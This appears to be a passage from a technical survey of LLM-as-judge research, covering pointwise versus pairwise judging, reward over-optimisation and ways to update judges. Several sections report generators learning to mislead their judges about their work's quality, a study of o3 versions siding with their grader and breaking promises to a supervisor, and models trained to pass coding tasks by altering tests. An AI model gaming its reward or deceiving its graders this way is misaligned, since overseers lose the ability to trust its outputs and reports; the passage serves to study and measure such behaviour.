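Averaging helped the pointwise judge much more than voting helped the pairwise one. On PPE as a whole, which also includes human preferences, averaging 32 scores for each answer raised the 70B pointwise judge from 57.8% to 70.0%, partly by breaking ties. A majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the 70B pairwise judge from 69.6% to 70.4%. The two formats are therefore almost equal with 32 attempts, but the pairwise judge is much more accurate with only one attempt on this test. TIR-Judge also scored higher on pairs than on single answers at both of its sizes.

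### Adding pairs to a pointwise judge's training

Pairs can also help to train a judge that will only ever score single answers. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, start from answers labelled as passing or failing one criterion, such as containing no criminal content. These answers respond to different queries and vary in topic, length and tone, so the labels alone do not make clear which difference decides a pass. A small model can easily learn the wrong one. The researchers therefore add pairs of answers to the same query, one passing and one failing:

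1. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second answer to the query, intended to have the opposite label.
2. DeepSeek-R1 compares the two answers in both orders. If it identifies the passing answer correctly both times, the pair enters the training data in both orders. If not, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed limit.
3. An 8B Qwen model trains on the original single answers and the new pairs together. After training, it judges only single answers.

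An earlier judge, Prometheus 2, had combined the formats differently. Its developers trained a pointwise and a pairwise judge separately, then merged them by averaging their parameters, and found that this worked better than training one judge on both kinds of data. Zangooei and colleagues use an approximation to explain when each approach should win. Let θ_point and θ_pair be the best parameters for the two tasks. H_point and H_pair are the curvatures of the two training losses, which measure how sharply each loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If w is the share of pointwise examples in the data and λ is the weight on the pointwise judge in the merger, then:

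θ_joint = (w H_point + (1 − w) H_pair)⁻¹ (w H_point θ_point + (1 − w) H_pair θ_pair)

θ_merged = λ θ_point + (1 − λ) θ_pair

Suppose a parameter's best value is 0 for the pointwise task and 1 for the pairwise task, and w and λ are both one half. Joint training sets the parameter to 0.1 if the pointwise loss has nine times the curvature of the pairwise loss, and to 0.9 if the reverse is true. Merging gives 0.5 in both cases. Joint training can therefore set each parameter closer to the best value for the task whose data is more informative about it, whereas merging moves every parameter the same fraction of the way between the two tasks' best values.

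For the pairs to help, the theory requires two conditions:

- **The pairs must not pull the judge away from its best pointwise settings.** In symbols, the slope of the pairwise loss at θ_point should be close to zero. Building each pair from a pointwise example should achieve this, because a judge that labels both answers correctly can also say which one passes.
- **The pairs must be informative about the criterion.** The pairwise loss should have high curvature along the parameters that separate passing answers from failing ones. The two answers should therefore differ in whether they meet the criterion and in as little else as possible.

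One of the paper's examples fits the second condition poorly. The original answer to a query about how to pickpocket a stranger gives brief instructions, and the new answer is a refusal with advice on personal safety. The answers differ in tone and content as well as in safety, so a judge could learn from this pair only that refusals pass.

The researchers trained a separate judge for each of six criteria and scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passing and failing answers. The untrained model averaged 74.5. Training on single answers raised this to 87.9, and adding pairs raised it another 2.5 points, to 90.4. The gain from adding pairs was largest for detecting hallucinations, at 4.7 points, and smallest for safety, at 0.9, which is within the variation between runs. Merged judges averaged 86.6, lower than judges trained on single answers alone. They did best at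 the highest pointwise weight tested, 0.75, so a weight closer to 1 might have narrowed the gap.

This is consistent with Prometheus 2, whose two judges learned from separate datasets. Their errors were therefore less likely to coincide, and averaging could cancel some of them. Two judges trained on versions of the same examples will share more of their errors.

It is less clear that the pairwise format itself produced the 2.5 points. The pairs nearly doubled the number of training examples and added new answers from a much larger model. The researchers did not train a judge on those new answers as single examples, which would have separated the effect of the format from that of the extra data. They also trained each version only once, so their repeated runs measure variation in the judge's answers but not in its training.

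### Conflicting comparisons

Pairwise judging looks least reliable when the worse answer has the more appealing style. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, and had the model judge the answers again. Pairwise preferences switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time, compared with 9% for separate scores. Part of this gap may be because coarse scores register fewer changes of any kind, good or bad. But in another test, where a program could check which response followed the formatting instructions, making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy and left pointwise accuracy about the same.

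In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) found that neither pointwise nor pairwise judging was consistently better. They had 12 open models judge replies to hate speech on four qualities, including relevance and coherence, using three kinds of prompt. To compare the formats, they converted each model's pointwise scores into choices between replies. Overall, neither format agreed significantly better with experts, either for replies to the same message (p = 0.073) or for replies to different ones (p = 0.188).

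Models differed widely around that average. Four of the 12 gave the lowest score to every reply in 47 of their 48 tests, so the choices converted from those scores were all ties. Models that varied their scores sometimes did much better when scoring replies separately than when comparing them. On the coherence of replies to the same message, Qwen 2.5 72B had a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 with the experts when it scored replies separately and 0.25 when it compared them. The test may favour separate scores, though, because the experts had also scored the replies one by one, and about half of the resulting pairs were ties. The models also had to answer without writing any reasoning.

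The clearest result in favour of pairwise judging comes from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). Once several AI models get nearly every question in a test right, their scores no longer separate them. The researchers gave judges only correct solutions to easy questions and used the judgments to predict how capable each model would be on harder ones. For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26 when judges compared solutions in pairs and 1.01 when they scored each solution separately. Assuming that each new model matched the average of earlier ones gave an error of 1.37.

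The advantage of pairwise judging varied by subject. In coding, the error was 0.14 for pairwise judging and 1.41 for separate scores, but in science it was 0.21 and 0.31. Pairwise judging was significantly better than the simple assumption only in coding and cybersecurity. It also failed badly on models from early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. In mathematics, the judges underestimated the reasoning models, so the average squared error was 6.20 for those models and 0.24 for the others released in the same period.

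These results conflict less than they seem. When every solution is correct, absolute scores give little basis for telling models apart, but a comparison can reveal small differences in how two models solve a problem. The researchers also averaged over many comparisons to estimate a model's general ability, so an occasional wrong verdict had little effect. In the formatting test, however, each response either met the instructions or broke them, and comparing responses drew attention to differences that should not have affected the verdict.

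### When each format does better

Pointwise judging is better when developers need to know whether an output is good enough, for example whether it is safe to send to a user. A pairwise judge can pick the better of two answers even when both are unsafe. Pointwise scores also work well for explicit requirements that a judge can check in one output, and they are more resistant to a generator that learns to sound confident. They are usually more practical for large groups of outputs too. Even scoring each of eight outputs four times and averaging the results takes only 32 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56.

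Pairwise judging does better when the differences between answers are too small to show up in pointwise scores, and when there are few candidates or enough comparisons to average out random errors. Landesberg's large gain came from choosing between two answers. When Landesberg compared every pair among four answers and accounted for the tokens used, pairwise judging did worse than pointwise judging with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, though the GPT-5 test was only a pilot.

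Developers can also score every output and compare only those that tie for first place. If three of eight outputs tie, comparing each pair in both orders adds six calls to the eight used for scoring, for a total of 14. However, a good output won't be compared if it mistakenly gets a low score.

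## Training the generator with the judge as its reward

The last step of the loop trains the generator on the judge's ratings. With a pointwise judge, developers can use GRPO, which needs a score for each output. With a pairwise judge, they can use online DPO, in which the generator writes two outputs and the judge picks the preferred one. Unlike ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs, online DPO keeps drawing new pairs from the generator as it changes.

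Researchers usually test a judge on a fixed set of labelled outputs, and its agreement with those labels is its static accuracy. Training moves the generator's outputs away from that set, towards outputs the judge overrates as well as outputs that are good.

### Over-optimisation

Suppose a judge scores most stories exactly as a careful reader would, but gives 9 out of 10 to any story that ends with a speech about hope. The reader would give those stories a 3. If 1% of the test stories end this way, the judge is right about the other 99%. The generator also starts out writing such an ending 1% of the time, so about one GRPO group of eight in every 13 contains one. If the other seven stories in that group score 5, the story with the speech has the only positive advantage. Training therefore makes the speech more common, even as it improves the rest of the generator's writing. The averages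 might change like this:

| Stage of training | Stories with the speech | Score of the other stories | Judge's average | Reader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 10% | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| End | 80% | 6.5 | 8.5 | 3.7 |

Both averages rise up to the middle. After that, the generator over-optimises: its score from the judge keeps rising while its quality by a better measure falls. The judge hasn't changed, but it now misjudges 80% of the generator's stories instead of 1%.

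Researchers often study over-optimisation with a reference judge, a stronger model that stands in for human judgment. The reference judge labels the training data for a smaller judge, the smaller judge provides the reward for training a generator, and the reference judge then rates the generator's outputs. Two studies from 2026 used this design and reached opposite conclusions about whether the smaller judge should reason before it answers.

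### Answer-only judges trained better story writers

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges and generators for creative writing. They took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32B Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs as the reference judge, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 further pairs, and trained judges of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, on those labels.

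The researchers trained two judges at each size. The answer-only judge was trained with SFT to name the better story and write nothing else. The reasoning judge wrote out its thinking first and was trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts. The researchers chose GRPO after comparing training methods on a 4B reasoning judge. The untrained model agreed with the reference on 60.0% of pairs. STaR raised this to 60.7%, copying a 32B model's reasoning to 64.7%, and GRPO to 83.2%.

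The GRPO reward included a bonus for being right in both orders, much like J1's stricter reward, but here it had almost no effect. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct judgment in a group, from 1 to 2. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which also doubled, so the advantages stayed the same.

The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train generators of 0.6B to 8B with online DPO. At each step, the generator wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. Pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out had no effect on training. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of stories for the reference to compare and turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning,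 and 200 points means 76%.

The table compares the highest rating that each generator reached. A positive number means that the answer-only judge trained the better generator.

| Generator | Judge | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
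| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five of those. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty in the reference's comparisons. Each generator had only one training run, so a second run could change the smaller gaps.

The 4B generators with 4B judges show over-optimisation directly. In a separate set of comparisons with its own Elo scale, the generator with the answer-only judge peaked at 961, and the one with the reasoning judge peaked at 803, at step 320. By step 460, the second generator's rating from its own judge had risen from 1,808 to 1,971, while its rating from the reference had fallen from 803 to 501. At that gap, the reference would prefer a step-460 story to a step-320 story only about 15% of the time. A generator trained with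 an untrained reasoning judge was slightly ahead by then, at 542, although it had been well behind ten steps earlier.

Training a reasoning judge for longer could also make it more accurate but less useful as a reward. One 4B judge's static accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better generator.

### Larger judges and larger generators

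Larger answer-only judges trained better generators, even when the judge was already larger than the generator. A 4B generator reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a 4B judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. (These ratings are on the scale of the eight-setting table, so they can't be compared with the 961 and 803.) Increasing the size of reasoning judges helped less steadily, and the generator's peak rating was 1,507 with the 8B judge and 1,451 with the 14B.

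Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 runs, using the average of each run's five best ratings. For answer-only judges, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with about 136 more rating points, and each doubling of the generator's size with about 176. The formula has six coefficients for only 16 runs, so it describes these results better than it predicts new ones.

Larger generators also peaked sooner when trained with a 4B reasoning judge. The 0.6B and 1.7B generators were still near their best at the end of training, but the 4B generator peaked around step 320 and the 8B around step 130. A more capable generator may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though the experiment didn't test this.

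### Were the stories better?

The reference's high ratings are weak evidence that people would like the stories. With a 4B generator and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's best checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others open identically.

The researchers also had a different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the best answer-only and reasoning checkpoints. It preferred the answer-only story in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges were 4B and in 25 of 40 when they were 14B. The total, 42 of 80, is too close to half to establish which kind of judge trained the better generator. The reference's ratings imply roughly 60 wins out of 80 for the answer-only stories, so the second judge favored them much less, if at all. It used different criteria, which may account for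 some of the difference.

### Why static accuracy is a poor guide

Static accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes differ in how they affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In their simplest case, the pressure to make an output more likely equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward.

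Suppose a generator gives a poor answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 39% and an excellent one 1%, and that these deserve rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.205. The pressure towards each of the better answers is:

- for the mediocre answer, 0.39 × (0.5 − 0.205) ≈ 0.115
- for the excellent answer, 0.01 × (1 − 0.205) ≈ 0.008

The generator therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first, and it can stay there for a very long time. If the judge wrongly gave the mediocre answer a 0, the average would fall to 0.01, and only the excellent answer would become more likely. This mistake makes the judge less accurate but can help the generator improve faster.

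Other mistakes do little harm, such as misjudging how bad a bad answer is or misrating an answer that the generator almost never gives. But the longer training lasts, the rarer an answer has to be for misrating it not to matter much, which is how a speech that starts in 1% of stories can end up in most of them. Shang and colleagues used the theory to design versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

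Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that the judge's marking scale matters too. They trained small generators to answer medical and scientific questions, using untuned models as judges to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Marks from 0 to 10 produced a better generator than true-or-false marks in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 with the stronger judge. Yet the finer marks made that judge less accurate in all four settings where its accuracy was measured. Finer marks produce fewer ties, so GRPO has fewer groups of identically scored answers, which it can't learn from.

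The same researchers varied when the judge wrote its critique. Training with judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best generator in 12 of 16 settings, though many differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. The results support the finding that reasoning first can make a judge a worse source of rewards.

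### Reasoning judges that learned from the reference

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), found the reverse. The task was to follow general instructions. The reference was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons at length before it scores an output from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its ratings. Answer-only judges learned to give only a score. Reasoning judges first learned to copy the reference's reasoning and scores, and then trained with GRPO. The researchers then used the judges' scores to train three generators of 4B to 8B parameters, also with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps.

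Every judge ended up giving its generators close to the highest possible score, but the reference's ratings depended on how the judge had been trained. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's ratings of the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B answer-only | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
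| 14B answer-only, given the reference's marking criteria | 89.7 | rose, then collapsed |
| 4B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | rose, then collapsed |
| 8B reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | rose, then collapsed |
| 4B reasoning, copied the reference first | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, copied the reference first | 89.3 | kept rising |

Static accuracy would have been a bad way to choose among these judges. The 14B answer-only judge agreed with the reference more often than the best 4B reasoning judge, but its generators still collapsed. The two 4B reasoning judges were less than a point apart in accuracy but produced opposite results. Larger answer-only judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it.

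The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained some 8B judges on shorter reasoning from the reference. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens (words or parts of words) led to worse over-optimisation than those that wrote about 200, and neither did as well as judges that wrote nearly 1,000. The judge also had to be large enough, since generators trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge eventually got worse too.

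The generators' success with the reference judge came partly from misleading it. The researchers read 100 outputs from an 8B Llama generator trained with the 4B reasoning judge. Instead of doing what the user had asked, the generator consistently wrote text that misled the judge about the quality of its work. This also worked on the reference judge, whose prompt already warned against such manipulation, and changing the prompt didn't stop it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public test Arena-Hard, where the generator beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time at creative writing.

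So these generators were over-optimised too, but the reference could not detect it. A judge that has copied the reference's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses. If so, a generator that learns to exploit those weaknesses will get higher scores from both the judge and the reference, even if its outputs have not improved.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
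|---|---|---|
| Task | writing stories | following general instructions |
| Generator's training | online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps |
| Judge's format | pairwise | mostly pointwise |
| Reasoning judge's training | GRPO on verdicts | copying the reference's reasoning, then GRPO |
| Reference judge | 32B, answers only | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first |
| Better generators came from | answer-only judges | reasoning judges |

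How the reasoning judges were trained probably explains much of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their judges only for correct verdicts, and the reference wrote no reasoning for the judges to copy. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges in nearly the same way, their generators collapsed too. In both studies, then, learning to reason from verdicts alone didn't make a judge a reliable source of rewards.

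The two studies still disagree about answer-only judges, which led to a collapse in the instruction-following study but only a modest decline in the story study, where generators lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training. This may be because the story generators trained for fewer steps, on smaller batches. A short run can make a judge look safer than it is. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a study from November 2026, the average reward from a judge never rose above the generator's true accuracy, which could be checked against an answer key. But each run produced only 25,600 outputs, while 1,200 steps in the instruction-following study produced more than a million.

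The choice of algorithm could also matter, because online DPO left out pairs on which the judge gave contradictory verdicts and GRPO had no such filter. DPO is less likely to have helped by keeping the generator close to its original version, because loosening that constraint generally raised the story generators' ratings, and adding a similar one to GRPO didn't prevent the collapse in the other study. The judge's format is also an unlikely explanation, since reasoning judges again did better in a smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues that used pairwise judges.

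Across the two studies, answer-only judges won when the reference only answered, and reasoning judges won when the reference reasoned. A judge may share more errors with a reference that works the same way, which would make its generator look better to that reference than it is. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this possibility for their own results, but their second judge can't settle it because it also answered without reasoning. A better test would have people, or references of both kinds, rate the same outputs from runs with each kind of judge.

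### Generators that side with their grader

A generator can over-optimise without knowing anything about its judge, but it could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and test for it in versions of OpenAI's o3. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

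Reward-seeking is usually hard to see, because a model that follows its grader behaves just like one that follows its developers whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs so that the two conflicted. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred a certain coding style and company leaders who preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is then:

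grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the leaders prefer it

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and 100 percentage points for one that always sides with the grader. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and users, and between the grader and an invented EU law.

They applied the method to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more in the later snapshots, whichever party was on the other side. Its choices between other parties changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

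Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. When the documents had taught the late snapshot that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. With the preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The early snapshot's rates were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty made it more honest, while the others had little effect.

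Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to pass by altering the tests. For one coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 points to 86 after this training in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run on mostly short coding tasks. The invented documents described an automatic code grader, not a judge trained on human preferences, so we don't know whether the loops in the two reward studies would have the same effect. If they did, a more accurate judge would not be enough to fix the problem, because a generator that follows an accurate judge earns full reward and leaves training nothing to correct. The generator's behaviour may change only when the judge is wrong or absent.

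## Updating the judge as the generator changes

A judge can go out of date when training changes the generator's outputs or a newer model replaces the generator. Retraining the judge on recent outputs should keep it useful, but this requires new labels, which only help if their source has information the judge lacks.

### How trained judges age

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly judges go out of date by comparing judges trained on older and newer models' solutions to mathematics problems with known answers. The four older models, released between June and October 2024, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The five newer ones, released between September 2024 and March 2025, solved 42% to 50%. The judges were shown pairs of solutions by the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one in both orders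 of presentation.

The researchers trained three models as judges using SFT, DPO and a mixture of the two. The table shows accuracy differences in percentage points for the judges trained with DPO. An "old" judge learned from the older models' outputs and a "new" judge from the newer models'.

| Comparison | Llama 8B | Ministral 8B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge: newer outputs minus older outputs | −5.5 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
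| Newer outputs: new judge minus old judge | +7.0 | +4.3 | +4.4 |
| Newer outputs: new judge minus old judge given further training | +3.3 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Older outputs: new judge minus old judge | +0.2 | +0.7 | −2.3 |

All nine old judges, across the three training methods, scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer outputs than on older ones. Eight of the nine new judges did better on the newer outputs than on the older ones, so the newer outputs were not simply harder to judge. The new judges also remained usable on older outputs, scoring from 3.3 points below the old judges to 2.1 points above them. For two of the three models, further training the old judge on newer outputs worked about as well as training a new one from scratch.

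New questions caused larger losses. In 17 of 18 cases, judges did worse, by up to 10.2 points, on questions outside their training data than on new answers to questions in it. A judge may rely partly on memorized correct answers to its training questions. Developers who train a generator on a fixed set of prompts can reduce this loss by training the judge on the same prompts.

None of these models had trained against the judges. In a loop, over-optimisation could make a judge go out of date much faster than new model releases do.

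### When a judge labels its own training data

The cheapest way to label new outputs is to have the judge label them. Self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, used a similar method. One model wrote several responses to a prompt, scored them, and then trained with the highest-scoring response as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) accepts that this approach can work but warns that it may reinforce the judge's biases.

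Under the Bradley-Terry penalty, training a judge on its own labels makes it more confident in its mistakes. Suppose again that a judge overrates stories ending with a speech about hope, and that it scores one of them a point above a better story. If the judge supplies the label, the story with the speech counts as the winner and the penalty is −log sigmoid(1), or about 0.31. Training reduces the penalty by widening the lead. If a reader had labelled the better story as the winner, the penalty would be about 1.31, and training would narrow the lead and eventually reverse it.

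Training a judge on its own label therefore always widens the existing gap between the two scores. If the label is wrong, this reinforces the error, though correct verdicts on other pairs might still fix it. As the generator writes more speeches, they also make up more of the judge's next batch of training data. Majority voting, which Lin and colleagues used for their vision-language judges, would not remove such a consistent preference.

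### Fresh comments from an expert

Ye and Benton avoid this by going back to the expert for comments on the generator's latest outputs. Besides the story-writing task, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a proposed alignment research project, again with a stronger Claude model as the "expert". In both tasks, the judge started as a copy of the generator.

They measure success by how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

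performance recovered = (rating with the method − starting rating) / (full rating − starting rating)

The full rating is the expert's rating of a generator trained directly on the expert's own scores, with training stopped when the outputs became too repetitive. This training added 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 35% means gaining about 14 points for stories or 6 for plans. A generator that recovers 100% gets the same rating as the one trained on the expert's scores, but a human expert may still not consider its outputs excellent.

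Their first method changes only the judge's prompt:

1. The expert grades a sample of the generator's latest outputs and comments on them.
2. The expert model compares ten of its gradings with the judge's attempts and writes marking instructions for the judge. The researchers generate 10 or 20 versions and keep the three that agree best with the expert on 800 to 960 other gradings.
3. The generator trains for 50 steps on the judge's scores.
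4. The expert grades 100 new outputs. If its ratings have clearly fallen, the generator has over-optimised and the process returns to step 1. Otherwise, training continues from step 3.

This recovered up to 35% of performance for stories with about 3,000 expert gradings, 50 times fewer than direct training. Most of the gradings were used to choose instructions and check for over-optimisation. For Haiku 4.5, the method recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer gradings, but training on the original judge and stopping before the expert's ratings fell recovered 39%. That simple approach recovered only 8% for stories. In both tasks, rewriting the instructions a second or third time improved performance little further.

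The second method fine-tunes the judge to reproduce the expert's comments and scores. The researchers updated these judges at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation.

| Task | Gradings at the start | Gradings per update | Training steps between updates | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
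| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Research plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Research plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

Fine-tuning needed a third as many gradings as direct training to recover full performance on stories, and a tenth as many on Haiku 4.5's research plans. At five minutes per grading, a person would still need 250 hours to grade even the smallest starting batch.

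The comments seem to matter more than the scores. A judge trained only on scores, with as much data as the largest story run, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. That judge also scored without writing anything first, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on comments from the effect of writing before scoring. But with the same number of gradings, judges trained only on comments did as well as judges trained on both comments and scores.

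To test whether the updates themselves helped, the researchers also used the story judge from each round to train a new generator from the beginning. The judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained generator's stories, but after several hundred steps the later judges agreed with the expert more. Judges from the second and third rounds recovered full performance, but the first-round judge, which had seen only stories by the untrained generator, did not.

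Developers would save gradings if they could predict when a judge needs updating. Ye and Benton derive an approximation for one training step:

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × judge's advantage)

Here η is the size of the step. Suppose the judge gives four stories advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and the expert scores them 62, 55, 55 and 50. The average product is (−86.8 + 70) / 4 = −4.2, so training on the judge's scores should lower the expert's scores. In practice, the approximation usually predicted improvement even while the expert's ratings were falling. Measuring agreement between the judge and the expert also took around 1,000 gradings. Checking the expert's ratings directly was therefore more reliable and took less work.

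The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and a model is probably a more consistent expert than a person would be.

### Pairs with a built-in winner

J-Zero takes its labels from how the answers were made. It trains a task writer, a generator that answers the tasks, and a judge. In each round, the task writer earns more for tasks on which the generator gets low scores, with penalties for repetition and bad formatting. The generator then trains with GRPO on the tasks where the judge's scores vary most. Finally, the judge trains with the Bradley-Terry penalty on equal numbers of two kinds of pair:

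- **The generator's answer against the task writer's.** The generator's answer counts as better because only the generator has trained to answer tasks.
- **A split-task answer against a direct one.** The task writer divides a task into three to five parts, the generator answers each part, and the task writer combines the answers. The result counts as better than the generator's direct answer to the whole task.

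The labels do not depend on the judge's scores, so they can contradict its biases. They are still assumptions, and Chu and colleagues tested them by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. Excluding ties, Claude agreed with 88% of the first kind of label at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both models. It agreed with only 21% of the split-task labels in the first round but 70% to 80% in later rounds, once the generator could solve the parts reliably. With equal numbers of each kind, Claude agreed with only about 55% of the first round's labels overall, barely more than chance.

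The researchers then used a 4B generator to compare versions of the loop that update the judge in different ways. The scores are averages over tests with checkable answers and over open-ended tests graded by other models.

| Judge's training | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before any training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Judge frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Generator-against-task-writer pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
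| Split-task pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Both kinds of pair | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a frozen judge, the generator still made about 82% of its improvement on the checkable tests and 60% on the open-ended ones. It kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, while the generator with an updated judge was still improving after ten. With a smaller 3B judge, updating the judge added 0.6 points on checkable tests and 2.8 on open-ended ones. The researchers chose the final version of each generator by its scores on these same tests, which may inflate the results.

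J-Zero's judge starts as a reward model already trained on existing preference data, although the paper's subtitle describes self-evolution "from Zero Data". The updates add no new human preferences. They could also teach the judge to reward the style of split-task answers, such as their structure, instead of their quality. There is some evidence against this, since the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style.

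### Training the writer of the criteria

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the judge unchanged and trains a model to write better marking criteria for it. An 8B Qwen model both answers questions and writes the criteria, and a frozen 1.7B model scores the answers against them. The 8B model's training alternates between 50 steps of learning to answer and 50 steps of learning to write criteria, starting with answering.

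To learn to write criteria, it needs pairs with a known better answer. The main method compares the generator's current answer with one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier and treats the newer one as better. The reward for a set of criteria is:

reward = 0.7 × (judge's score for the better answer − its score for the other) + 0.3 × format

The format term is 1 if the criteria follow the required layout and 0 if they don't. If correctly formatted criteria lead the judge to score the newer answer 0.8 and the older one 0.5, the reward is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51. If both answers get the same score, the reward is 0.3.

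Training made the criteria more specific. For a question about the largest area a given perimeter can enclose, one criterion required "the correct maximum area of 144, derived from the given perimeter of 48". A small judge can check for the number 144 without solving the problem. But if the criteria writer gets the number wrong, the judge will mark down correct answers.

The resulting generator averaged 69.3% over 12 tests, compared with 67.5% when the untrained Qwen model wrote the criteria. Li and colleagues also trained the criteria writer first and then froze it while the generator learned. These generators scored 68.0% and 68.3%, depending on how the pairs were made. Comparing these scores with 69.3% is biased towards continued updating, because these runs had to use different kinds of pair, as a frozen generator has no older and newer answers to compare. With the same kinds of pair,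 continued updating scored 68.6% in both cases, a gain of only 0.6 and 0.3 points. Changing other settings often made a larger difference.

The rule that newer answers are better also fails when the generator has started to over-optimise, which is when correct labels matter most. The newer answers are then worse than the older ones but are still labelled as better, so the criteria writer is rewarded for criteria that favour the worse answers.

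### Attacking the criteria and repairing them

*EvoLM* rewards criteria that separate two answers, while Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, look for ways to cheat them. Their method, RRI, trains a model on medical tasks for which another model writes both the questions and the criteria, using medical reference works. Before the generator sees a task, the method tests its criteria:

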